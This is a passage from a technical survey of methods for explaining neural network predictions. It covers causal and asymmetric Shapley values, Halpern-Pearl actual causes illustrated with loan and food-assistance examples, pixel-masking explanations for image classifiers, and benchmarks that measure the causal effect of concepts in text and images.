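with the usual Shapley weights. If we set the glucose level from outside, it no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast does not change the probability of diabetes. Breakfast gets a value of zero, and glucose keeps a positive one. Do-Shapley values give zero to both, because neither causes diabetes.

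This describes diabetes better, but it does not describe the network. A good network must subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so if we increase C in its input and leave G alone, the predicted probability falls. Martin and Haufe criticize causal Shapley values for showing a negative effect of breakfast here, but these values accurately describe the network's output, averaged over two cases. If C joins first, a larger breakfast also raises glucose, the network subtracts exactly that increase, and the average output stays the same. If G joins first, a larger breakfast lowers the output. The negative average does not mean that breakfast protects against diabetes.

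Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight inputs and measured how the importance of one input changed when they took a second into account. Where the second input was mainly a common effect, conditioning on it usually changed the first input's importance considerably, while intervening on it left that importance almost unchanged. In this test, their method used causal graphs that an algorithm had inferred from the data, which is possible for linear models with non-Gaussian noise.

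They also applied the method to measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists consider known, with the protein PKA as the target. Considered alone, the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with PKA. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This shows that the method preserves the simple association, but not that the association is the correct measure of PKC's importance, because nobody knows what that importance is.

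Cc-Shapley values need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and computing the value for each input requires training two models for every set of other inputs. The method assumes no hidden common causes and requires variables with a fixed meaning, which rules out the pixels of ordinary photographs.

### When the assumed graph is wrong

Both do-Shapley and cc-Shapley values depend on the causal graph. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to errors in it. Their simulations all used the correct graph, so the small errors they report show how well the method works when the graph is correct.

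The effect of assuming the wrong causal graph is easy to calculate in simple cases. *Causal Shapley Values* considers a linear network f = βx₂ whose inputs have mean 0, with x₂ equal to αx₁ on average. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ receives an attribution of αβx₁/2. If x₂ causes x₁, or a hidden factor causes both, x₁ receives an attribution of 0. With α = 0.8, β = 1 and x₁ = 1, reversing the arrow between x₁ and x₂ moves 0.4 of the attribution from one input to the other. All these graphs fit the data equally well, so neither a better fit nor more data would reveal the mistake.

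The asymmetric variant is even more sensitive. In the example where the output is 1 only if exactly one of two independent inputs is 1, each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we declare that x₁ comes before x₂, even though neither influences the other, the values become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

A wrong graph can also bring back the error that a method was designed to remove. Suppose an analyst of the breakfast data assumes that glucose causes diabetes and that breakfast affects both. By a result Martin and Haufe prove, intervening on the other inputs is then equivalent to observing them. Cc-Shapley values computed with this graph therefore equal conditional Shapley values, and a large breakfast again appears to be evidence against diabetes.

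Methods that use a causal graph to find actual causes depend on its arrows in the same way. Someone unsure about an arrow can compute the values under every plausible graph and report the range. For the copied input x₂, causal Shapley values range from 0 to 0.25. The interventional value is 0 under all these graphs, because it describes only the program.

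## Finding the minimal set of features that caused a prediction

A Shapley value gives every input a share of the prediction. A rejected loan applicant may instead want to know which set of features led to the rejection, in the sense that changing them would have reversed it. The most widely used definition of such a set comes from Halpern and Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it, and recent work on neural networks uses this version.

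### The three conditions

Take a structural causal model, a context u and an outcome φ, such as "the bank rejected the application". A set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: In the context u, X has the values x and φ occurs.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with the actual values w, such that φ does not occur under do(X = x′, W = w).
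- AC3: No smaller set contained in X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out events that never happened, and AC3 removes irrelevant additions to a cause. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The set W in AC2 is called a contingency. We hold its variables at their actual values while we change the candidate cause, even if they would normally respond to the change. If W is empty, AC2 is the legal "but for" test: without X, the outcome would not have occurred.

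*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the definition needs contingencies. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Let M = 1 if the applicant is a man, B = 1 if they have bad credit, and F = 1 if they fail a credit check. Then F = M ∧ B, and the bank approves the loan if M ∧ ¬F. For Alice, M = 0, B = 1 and F = 0.

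If we change only her gender, she fails the check and the bank still rejects her. If we change only her credit, the bank still rejects her because she is a woman. The "but for" test therefore finds no single cause. But Alice did not actually fail a check, so AC2 lets us hold F at 0. With M = 1 and F = 0, the bank approves the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not, because the bank rejects women under every contingency. Urbaniak and colleagues report that Shapley values split the responsibility roughly evenly between gender and credit.

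This result depends on including F in the model. Without F, the bank approves if M ∧ ¬B, which gives every applicant the same decision as before. Now we have to change both gender and credit to reverse the rejection, so the minimal cause is the pair. Halpern discusses the same effect in a story about two people who throw rocks at a bottle, where we can identify whose rock broke it only if the model includes variables for whose rock hit. The decisions alone therefore don't determine what caused one of them, and the person building the causal model has to choose its intermediate variables. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage and admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causality is the right one.

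### Causes, sufficient sets and scores

A minimal sufficient set is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and that has no smaller subset that does the same. Logicians call it an abductive explanation. Two small networks show how it differs from an actual cause and from an importance score. Each network has two inputs, and both inputs and the output are 1 in the prediction to be explained. The Shapley values are calculated with independent inputs that are each 1 half the time.

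| Output is 1 if | Minimal causes | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs are 1 | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} | 3/8 each |
| at least one input is 1 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} | 1/8 each |

Changing either input reverses the output of the first network, but we have to change both to reverse the output of the second. In each network, the two inputs have equal Shapley values, so these values do not show whether changing one input is enough. An actual cause does show this, but not how much each input contributes.

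If the features do not affect one another, every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every cause. Otherwise we could change the cause without touching the sufficient set, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. With true-or-false features, we can therefore work out all the minimal sufficient sets from all the minimal causes, and vice versa.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, compute sufficient sets for networks that recognize handwritten digits. They translate the network into logical formulas and use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Their method guarantees that explanations contain no completely irrelevant pixels, while Shapley values computed with SHAP do not guarantee this. But the method requires unusually simple networks. Theirs had one hidden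 layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and their weights were limited to either 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1. The best network for all ten digits was about 92% accurate.

### A loan application, step by step

Strobel, Azeem and Leue, in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find actual causes when the features do affect one another. In their main example, a network predicts the risk that a borrower will default, and the bank classifies anyone with a score of at least 0.5 as high risk. The network uses five true-or-false features: high income (X₁), negative cashflow (X₂), high expenses (X₃), unsecured exposure (X₄) and a guarantor (X₅). Three of them depend on others:

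- X₃ = X₁ ⊕ U₃
- X₂ = (X₃ ∧ ¬X₁) ⊕ U₂
- X₄ = (X₂ ∧ ¬X₅) ⊕ U₄

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", so a background factor U reverses the usual rule when U = 1. For this applicant, X₁ = 1, X₅ = 0, U₂ = 1, U₃ = 0 and U₄ = 1. The equations give X₃ = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, X₂ = (1 ∧ 0) ⊕ 1 = 1 and X₄ = (1 ∧ 1) ⊕ 1 = 0. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's score is 0.66, which means high risk.

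We now change one feature at a time, recompute the features that depend on it, and run the network.

| Change | Held fixed | New input (X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ = 0 | nothing | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.41 |
| X₂ = 0 | nothing | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | at least 0.5 |
| X₂ = 0 | X₄ = 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | below 0.5 |
| X₁ = 0 | nothing | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | at least 0.5 |
| X₄ = 1 | nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | at least 0.5 |
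| X₅ = 1 | nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | at least 0.5 |

High expenses are a cause without any contingency. Removing the negative cashflow changes X₄ to (0 ∧ 1) ⊕ 1 = 1, so the applicant now has unsecured exposure and remains high risk. If we also hold X₄ at its actual value of 0, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is a cause too. Income, unsecured exposure and the guarantor are not causes under any contingency.

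The remaining 26 sets have two or more features. Of these, 22 contain expenses or cashflow and so fail AC3, and the other four do not reverse the classification. The applicant's classification therefore has exactly two minimal causes, high expenses and negative cashflow. Its only minimal sufficient set consists of both. Strobel and colleagues consider the causes more informative, because the sufficient set does not show that changing either feature is enough to reverse the classification. We could infer that only if we also knew there was no other minimal sufficient set.

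The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but we can also grade causes by their responsibility. Strobel and colleagues define responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest contingency that works. High expenses have a responsibility of 1, and negative cashflow has a responsibility of 1/2.

The second number depends on a questionable detail of the equations. With U₄ = 1, this applicant would acquire unsecured exposure by improving their cashflow, which is a strange effect for a background factor to have. If the factor instead simply protects the applicant from exposure, removing the negative cashflow leaves X₄ at 0, no contingency is necessary, and the responsibility of cashflow rises from 1/2 to 1. Both versions of the equations fit everything we know about this applicant.

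### Searching by bounds and branching

A complete search considers changing each variable, holding it fixed, or letting it respond. At least one variable must change, so five variables allow 3⁵ − 2⁵ = 211 combinations, and 28 allow about 23 trillion. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues starts with the smallest candidate causes and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. To examine many contingencies at once, it leaves the role of every variable outside the candidate undecided and computes a range that must contain the network's score under all of them. It first replaces the logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results for 0 and 1. For example, a ∧ b becomes ab, and a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab. It then computes the lowest and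 highest possible value of each feature, and then of each neuron, layer by layer.

If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no contingency can reverse the classification, and the algorithm drops the candidate. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. If the range includes scores on both sides of 0.5, the algorithm picks an undecided variable and considers two cases, one in which it holds the variable fixed and one in which the variable responds. It repeats this until every case is settled.

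For the guarantor, the first range is 0.35 to 0.83, which is inconclusive because it includes 0.5. The algorithm then splits the cases by unsecured exposure, and both new ranges are above 0.5, so three range computations rule out all 16 contingencies. The ranges can be wider than necessary but never too narrow, so the algorithm finds every minimal cause and reports no false ones. In the worst case, it does more work than trying every combination, so its speed depends on settling most cases early.

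Strobel and colleagues tested the new algorithm on randomly generated causal models, with nine runs for each number of variables and a limit of 180 seconds per run. A cause had to move the network's output by more than 0.3. All runs with up to 28 variables finished, and the median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. At 30 variables a third of the runs timed out, and at 34 all of them did. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 variables, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the new algorithm. With ten variables, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 96 to 8,160 had little effect on the time.

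We can solve larger problems if we look only for small causes. With a limit of eight features per cause, some runs with 56 variables finished in time. But in the unrestricted runs, only 59.4% of the minimal causes had eight features or fewer, so the limited search can miss many of them.

Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the search by sampling. They estimate how strongly the outcome depends on the candidate on average, over randomly drawn contingencies and replacement values, rather than checking whether any contingency reveals a dependence. The resulting graded score agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on a small synthetic model. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare contingency reveals, and the score depends on the probabilities the analyst assigns to the contingencies.

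### What happens without the causal graph

Many methods treat features as independent, which amounts to deleting all the arrows between them in the causal model. In the loan example, a second applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure, a guarantor and no negative cashflow, and the network again predicts high risk. With the arrows, income alone is a cause, because raising it also changes expenses and cashflow. The other minimal cause is high expenses together with unsecured exposure, with cashflow held fixed. Without the arrows, no single feature is enough, and the minimal causes are three pairs: income and expenses, income and exposure, and expenses and exposure.

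Strobel and colleagues measured this effect on 111 of their random test cases. Without the arrows, the algorithm found 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, but it recovered only a third of the true minimal causes. Most of the sets it found still reversed the prediction but contained more features than necessary.

They also studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a sample of households to find errors in earlier decisions about benefits. They trained a network on data from 43,771 households to predict which cases contained errors, then explained why it flagged certain households for review. The network used 20 true-or-false features. Ten came directly from the data, such as whether the household included an elderly person, and the other ten were derived from these using the program's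 regulations. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles.

The median number of minimal causes per profile was 23 with the causal graph and 50 without it. Of the 1,118 causes found without the graph, 14.9% were spurious under the graph and another 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with it. The network was weak, with 62.8% accuracy against 60.3% for always giving the more common answer, but the two searches can still be compared because they explain the same network.

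Strobel and colleagues called a set spurious if the network still flagged the household after they changed the features in the set and recomputed the ten derived features according to the regulations. AC2 also allows a contingency, in which other features are held at their actual values, but this check does not. If all other features are held, the network receives the same input that removed the flag in the search without the graph. Every set found without the graph therefore also meets AC2 with the graph, and can fail to be a cause only because it is not minimal. Negative cashflow in the first loan example would also fail the check, because recomputing unsecured exposure keeps the applicant at high risk, yet it is one of the paper's two actual causes. The 14.9% is better understood as the share of changes that would not remove the flag if the regulations applied to the changed household.

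A contingency can describe an impossible case. For example, a household may qualify automatically because it receives a certain benefit. AC2 lets us remove the benefit while holding the automatic qualification fixed, a combination no real household could have. Halpern discusses an extension that excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened. The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues has no such filter, so using a causal graph does not guarantee realistic inputs.

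The method assumes that the graph and all its equations are correct. The food-assistance rules are a favorable case because they are written down, but the model still left out deductions, state waivers and special households. In lending or medicine, someone would have to estimate the equations. All variables must also be true or false, so a threshold has to classify each income as "high" or "not high". Strobel and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work, because an exact search would then have infinitely many combinations to consider.

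### Finding causes in images by masking

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) treats pixels as causally independent, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, so its method needs no causal graph. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the original label when every other pixel is set to a fixed value.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the tool ReX approximates it. It randomly divides the image into four rectangles and tests the network on the 14 combinations that keep some but not all of them, masking the rest. It then gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1, and if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each gets 1/5.

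ReX divides the responsible rectangles again and repeats the test on the smaller pieces. If the network needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one intact while it divides the other. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility. Because the first division affects the result, ReX repeats the procedure from 20 random divisions and averages the responsibilities. Finally, it starts with a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

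Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools by applying the same last step to each tool's ranking of pixels. For the image classifier ResNet50 and photographs from the ImageNet collection, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average. The figure was 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations; 6.5% for LIME, which fits a simple model to masked images; and 66.9% for a version of SHAP. For a vision transformer, which has a different design, ReX's explanations covered 16.9% of the image and LIME's covered 22.5%. ReX took about six seconds per image.

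These results show that ReX ranks pixels well for restoring a label from a masked image, which is also the test it uses to build the ranking. A more independent test added black patches that did not change the network's label. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation was outside the patch, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM. However, the patches were small, so even a poor ranking could score almost as high as ReX. The version of SHAP that needed two-thirds of the image scored 92%.

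All of this depends on the value that replaces the masked features. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, use ReX's default value of zero and acknowledge that almost every masked image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

ReX establishes sufficiency only for one way of filling in the other pixels. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how weak this guarantee can be. ResNet50 labels one photograph "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels is enough to produce that label. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A set that is sufficient however the other pixels are filled in would be an abductive explanation, as in the digit networks of Kar and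 colleagues.

Kelly and Chockler also define necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of pixels that change the label when masked. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, a necessary explanation is an actual cause of the label in the original image, if masking is the only change we allow. To find a sufficient explanation, we apply the same test to the fully masked image and look for the pixels we must restore to obtain the label. The two sets can differ, and for a network like the one in the ladybug example they can have no pixels in common.

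A complete explanation is a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the original label. The network assigns that label when given only these pixels and a different one when given only the rest. Removing the complete explanation from the ladybug image changed the label to leaf beetle. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking an area around the snout changed the label to guenon, another monkey, which suggests that the network used the snout to tell the two species apart.

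A set of pixels that is sufficient to restore the label may leave the network less confident in it. For one photograph of a washbasin, the confidence was 0.6 for the whole image but only 0.04 for a sufficient set of pixels. A complete explanation raised it to 0.757. Kelly and Chockler then added further pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, to lower the confidence until it matched that of the original image. This took 82% of the image.

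They repeated the analysis with three networks and three collections of photographs. With ReX's ranking, about 4% of the image was enough for the label on average, but matching the original confidence took about 53%. The small area highlighted in a typical explanation is therefore enough for the label but not for the confidence. LIME's and Grad-CAM's rankings needed 54% and 59% to match the confidence, so the tools differed much less on this measure than on how much of the image was sufficient for the label.

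### Why one prediction has several causes

In Strobel and colleagues' random tests, 68.7% of the completed runs found more than one minimal cause, 13% found exactly one and 18.3% found none. One reason a prediction can have multiple causes is that it may need several conditions at once. The loan applicant was high risk only because expenses were high and cashflow was negative, so changing either one was enough to change the prediction.

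Redundancy can also produce many minimal causes. In Halpern's example of a 17 to 2 vote, the other candidate would have won 10 to 9 if eight of the 17 voters had switched sides, but seven would not have been enough. Each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight is therefore a minimal cause. A network that adds up many weak pieces of evidence can have a large number of causes for the same reason. Features that depend on one another add still more causes, since a fact and its consequences can each appear in one.

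Images often contain several sufficient explanations too. Chockler and colleagues found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish, each enough to produce the label. In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tire alone was enough, and so was the front tire with a small piece of the rear one.

This redundancy affects a common test of explanations, which deletes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. A lower score is supposed to mean a better explanation. The starfish scored 0.32, and a bison with a single important area scored 0.1. Chockler and colleagues argue that the starfish's score reflects the number of explanations in the image rather than a poor ranking of pixels, because the network can still recognize a starfish from the areas that remain.

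Strobel and colleagues report all minimal causes because reporting only one could hide other independent reasons for a decision. But 23 causes for one household are a lot for a caseworker to read. About a third of the causes in the food-assistance study were single features, which are the easiest to understand. Even a single-feature cause may be impossible to act on directly, because it can be a derived feature such as eligibility, which changes only when the household's income, assets or other circumstances do.

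## Measuring the effect of a human concept on one prediction

Suppose a network screens job applications and rejects an applicant with three years of work experience. The applicant wants to know whether ten years would have changed the result. Experience has no input variable of its own. It affects the dates, job titles, project descriptions and perhaps the tone of the application, so to answer the question, a person or a program must write the application that the applicant would have submitted after ten years of work.

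Images raise the same difficulty. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) discusses a classifier that recognizes doctors. To find out how much it relies on a doctor being male, we would need the same photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues describe an image as the product of its concepts. Concepts C₀, …, Cₖ and background factors ε determine the image through some process g, so I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε), and the classifier f computes its output from I. For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define the causal concept effect as

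CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The subscript g matters because pasting a car into a street scene and photographing the street with a car parked in it are different processes, and a classifier may respond to them differently.

This effect is an average over images. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual effect for a single text x:

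ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x).

Here c is the concept's actual value, c′ is the alternative, and u is the situation behind the text, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. The expectation averages over the different texts that could describe that evening with the concept changed. If the process can produce only one such text, the individual effect is the difference between two outputs.

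Goyal and colleagues show why correlation is a poor substitute for a causal measure. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they switched the color of each test bar, the predictions stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of color was zero. They also applied TCAV, which finds a direction in the activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it, then measures how sensitive the output is to changes along that direction. TCAV gave color the maximum score of 1.0 despite its zero causal effect.

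### What else may change

The definition by Goyal and colleagues assumes that we can change one concept and leave all the others unchanged. They note that this fails for concepts that exclude one another. It is also questionable when one concept causes another. For example, an applicant with ten years of experience would probably also have more certificates, so we have to decide whether the new application should mention the extra certificates. We measure the direct effect of experience if it doesn't, and the total effect, which includes everything that follows from the extra years, if it does.

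Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, measure total effects. One of their causal models describes nurses, and it computes a nurse's department as

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + ε),

limited to the codes 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, code 1 is intensive care, and code 2 is psychiatry. Take a man whose race has the code 0 and whose background factor ε is 0.8. His result is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. If we change his gender and keep ε, the result is 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. One of the paper's pairs of interviews contains exactly this change: a male psychiatric nurse becomes a female nurse in intensive care. Any change in the network's prediction then reflects both gender and department.

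The effect to measure depends on the question, as with gender and education in the lending example. Every method for estimating concept effects assumes that nothing changes except the concept and, for a total effect, whatever the concept would change. The methods differ in who or what has to ensure this.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

When a person rewrites a text to give the concept a new value, the explanation depends on that person's judgment of what else would change as a result. A language model can do the rewriting faster. Its prompt can list confounders, which influence both the concept and the text and must stay fixed, and mediators, which the concept influences and which may change. But its edit still relies on a guess about how the mediators would change in this case.

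In matching, we search a collection for a text that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original, instead of writing a new one. We then compare the network's outputs for the two texts. This assumes that the collection contains a close enough match and that the measure of similarity includes everything else that affects the output. If we require all other concepts to be equal, we also hold the mediators fixed, so the comparison estimates a direct effect.

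Concept erasure removes a concept from the network's activations without changing the text. The method LEACE replaces the activations h with h′ = Ph + b, where P and b make the covariance between h′ and the concept zero while changing h as little as possible. No linear classifier can then detect the concept, but a nonlinear classifier or the network's later layers still might. If experienced applicants in the data are usually well educated, erasing experience also removes some information about education. Erasure can only make a concept absent, which is meaningful for a symptom but not for a person's age.

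### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB was the first large collection of human edits for testing such methods. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else constant. In a simplified example, a four-star review praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter. When the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, its rating drops to two stars.

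The collection grew to 15,089 texts, and five other workers labeled each one. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the targeted opinion had changed as intended. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised a BERT model's predictions by 1.42 stars. For food, the two increases were close, at 1.84 and 1.90 stars.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods could predict the individual effects without seeing the edited texts. Their baseline, a crude form of matching, picked a random review with the desired combination of opinions and subtracted the network's output for the original review from its output for the random one. None of the six other methods, which included TCAV and two that removed the concept from the activations, clearly beat the baseline. One of the removal methods tied with it at predicting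 the direction of the effects.

### A test with a known source of texts

A human edit is a guess at what the diner would have written. Toker and colleagues removed this guess in LIBERTy by building the process that produces the texts. For each of three tasks, they wrote a structural causal model whose equations determine the concepts. The language model GPT-4o turns these concepts into a text of about 300 to 350 words. To vary the texts, they also give GPT-4o a persona, such as a few facts about someone's hobbies, and a template taken from the structure of a real text. To create a counterfactual, they keep the persona, the template and all background factors fixed, change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

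One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, from which a network predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. Another contains posts on a medical forum by people with migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The third contains personal statements by job applicants, whom a network rates on a three-point scale. The datasets have 1,317, 932 and 998 pairs of original and counterfactual texts, respectively. In the causal model for job applicants, gender, race and age influence education. Education and age influence work experience, which affects the rating both directly and through certificates.

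The researchers explained the predictions of five networks. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the tasks, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. All five date from 2024 or earlier.

Two measures compare an explanation with the true individual effects. The error distance averages three kinds of numerical difference between them, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness takes two possible changes to the same text and checks whether the explanation ranks their effects correctly for each possible label. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guesses about unequal effects would score about 0.5. Suppose more education would raise the probability of the top rating by 0.30 and a different age would raise it by 0.10. An explanation that gives these changes 6 and 2 points ranks them correctly, though its numbers are far off. One that estimates 0.15 and 0.20 is much closer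 numerically but ranks them in the wrong order.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted values of concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
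| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method used a DeBERTa encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it to predict the task's labels, then averaged over the three most similar texts that had the desired concept value. This method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its error distance was 0.16 when the network being explained was also a DeBERTa model and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o, probably because two DeBERTa models trained on the same task respond to similar features of a text. Training on the labels may also bias the method toward finding small effects, because the encoder places texts with similar labels close together, which makes them more likely to be matched.

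Language model edits did worse than every form of matching, although Toker and colleagues report that such edits had beaten matching on CEBaB in a 2023 study by Yair Gat and colleagues. Toker's team used a prompt that listed confounders and mediators, which they describe as the best of four. Their comparison on the job applications favored another prompt, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 rather than 0.54, but the difference is too small to change the ranking of the methods.

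The low score for erasure deserves less weight. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers computed the LEACE projection from final-layer activations but applied it at the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into numbers. A projection fitted to one layer may not remove the concept from another.

LIBERTy also measures how strongly each network responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers trained them to be. In the job applications, changing an applicant's age moved GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by 0.355 in total, compared with 0.613 for DeBERTa. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any other network, at 0.724. It also responded less than DeBERTa to medical symptoms, which developers would not want it to ignore. A simpler explanation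 is that GPT-4o was not trained on LIBERTy's training data and so did not learn its patterns.

### Whether synthetic texts are a fair test

LIBERTy uses texts generated by language models and invented causal models. Toker and colleagues defend this by arguing that an explanation must be faithful to the network, whatever the world is like. If a network gives different outputs for two texts, the difference is real even if both texts are artificial. They also had 13 people rate samples of the texts on a five-point scale. The raters gave the texts 4.85 for fluency and gave pairs of texts 4.44 for how plausibly the same person could have written both under different circumstances. The researchers add that language models write a growing share of real texts.

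Their reply about faithfulness is convincing for each pair of texts, but it doesn't establish that the pair isolates the concept. In the nurse example, the man says he first trained as a registered nurse and later became a licensed practical nurse. In the counterfactual, the woman trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. In the causal model, neither gender nor department requires this change. GPT-4o introduced it when rewriting the interview, and a network that predicts violence could respond to it. In the job applications, the raters could find or infer only 84.7% of the concept values, so some interventions may have left no trace in the text.

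For the counterfactuals to be exact, GPT-4o must also give the same text each time it gets the same prompt. Toker and colleagues set it to always choose the most probable word. This removes random sampling, but rounding differences between server batches can still change the text.

The ranking of methods is harder to generalize than the individual effects. Matching draws on 500 texts from the same causal model, templates and personas as the test cases, so close matches are easier to find than among real applications. An editing model has to reproduce GPT-4o's complete rewrite with a targeted edit, and it has no access to the background factor that would have put a particular nurse in intensive care. On CEBaB, where people had made targeted edits, language models predicted the result well. Matching is therefore better supported for total effects when many comparable texts are available. For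 the direct effect of a single concept in an unusual application, a careful edit may still be better, but LIBERTy doesn't test this.

### Changing an image by degrees

For images, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator on the classifier's own data and used it to produce pairs of images meant to differ in one concept. They warn that such a generator can learn the correlations it is supposed to remove. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in the data, an image generated to include a bicycle may also include a car.

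Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), edit the original image instead. They give an image editor an instruction such as darkening a dog's fur and gradually increase how closely the editor follows it. This produces a series of images, and the network classifies each one. Their score is the average size of the change in the output from one step to the next:

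E[|∇ₓF|] ≈ (1/n) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|,

where x is the strength of the property, Iₓ is the image at that strength, F is the network and n is the number of images. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

Changing a concept gradually can reveal effects that comparing only two images would miss. Penzel and Denzler imagine a network that estimates age from a photograph of a young person with brown hair. As the hair turns gray, the estimated age rises. But once the hair is completely white, the network may again predict a young person, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last images would suggest that hair color has no effect.

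They tested the method on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on animals of all colors, another only on dark cats and light dogs, and the last only on light cats and dark dogs. When the editor darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased networks changed their prediction and the unbiased one did not. The scores were closer together, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, whose confidence had shifted, but not enough to change its prediction. Darkening the background produced scores of at most 0.0006. A statistical test, which compares the score with those from 10,000 random reorderings of the images, found every one of these effects significant, so significance is little evidence that an effect is large enough to matter.

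Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the biased networks, its predictions were correct in 82% to 84% of cases, compared with at most 68% for methods that highlight important pixels. The comparison is weak because the score is computed from the same outputs whose change it predicts.

The method doesn't require an image editor. The researchers took the colorful patches that often appear next to harmless moles in a public collection and blended them into photographs of skin. A ResNet18 network trained on images with this correlation scored 0.0053, and one trained without patches scored 0.0006. Adding a patch made the biased network classify melanomas as harmless. The researchers knew exactly which pixels they had changed. With an image editor, someone has to check by eye that only the fur became darker in the series, and Penzel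 and Denzler acknowledge that some edits failed.

### Minimal sets of concepts

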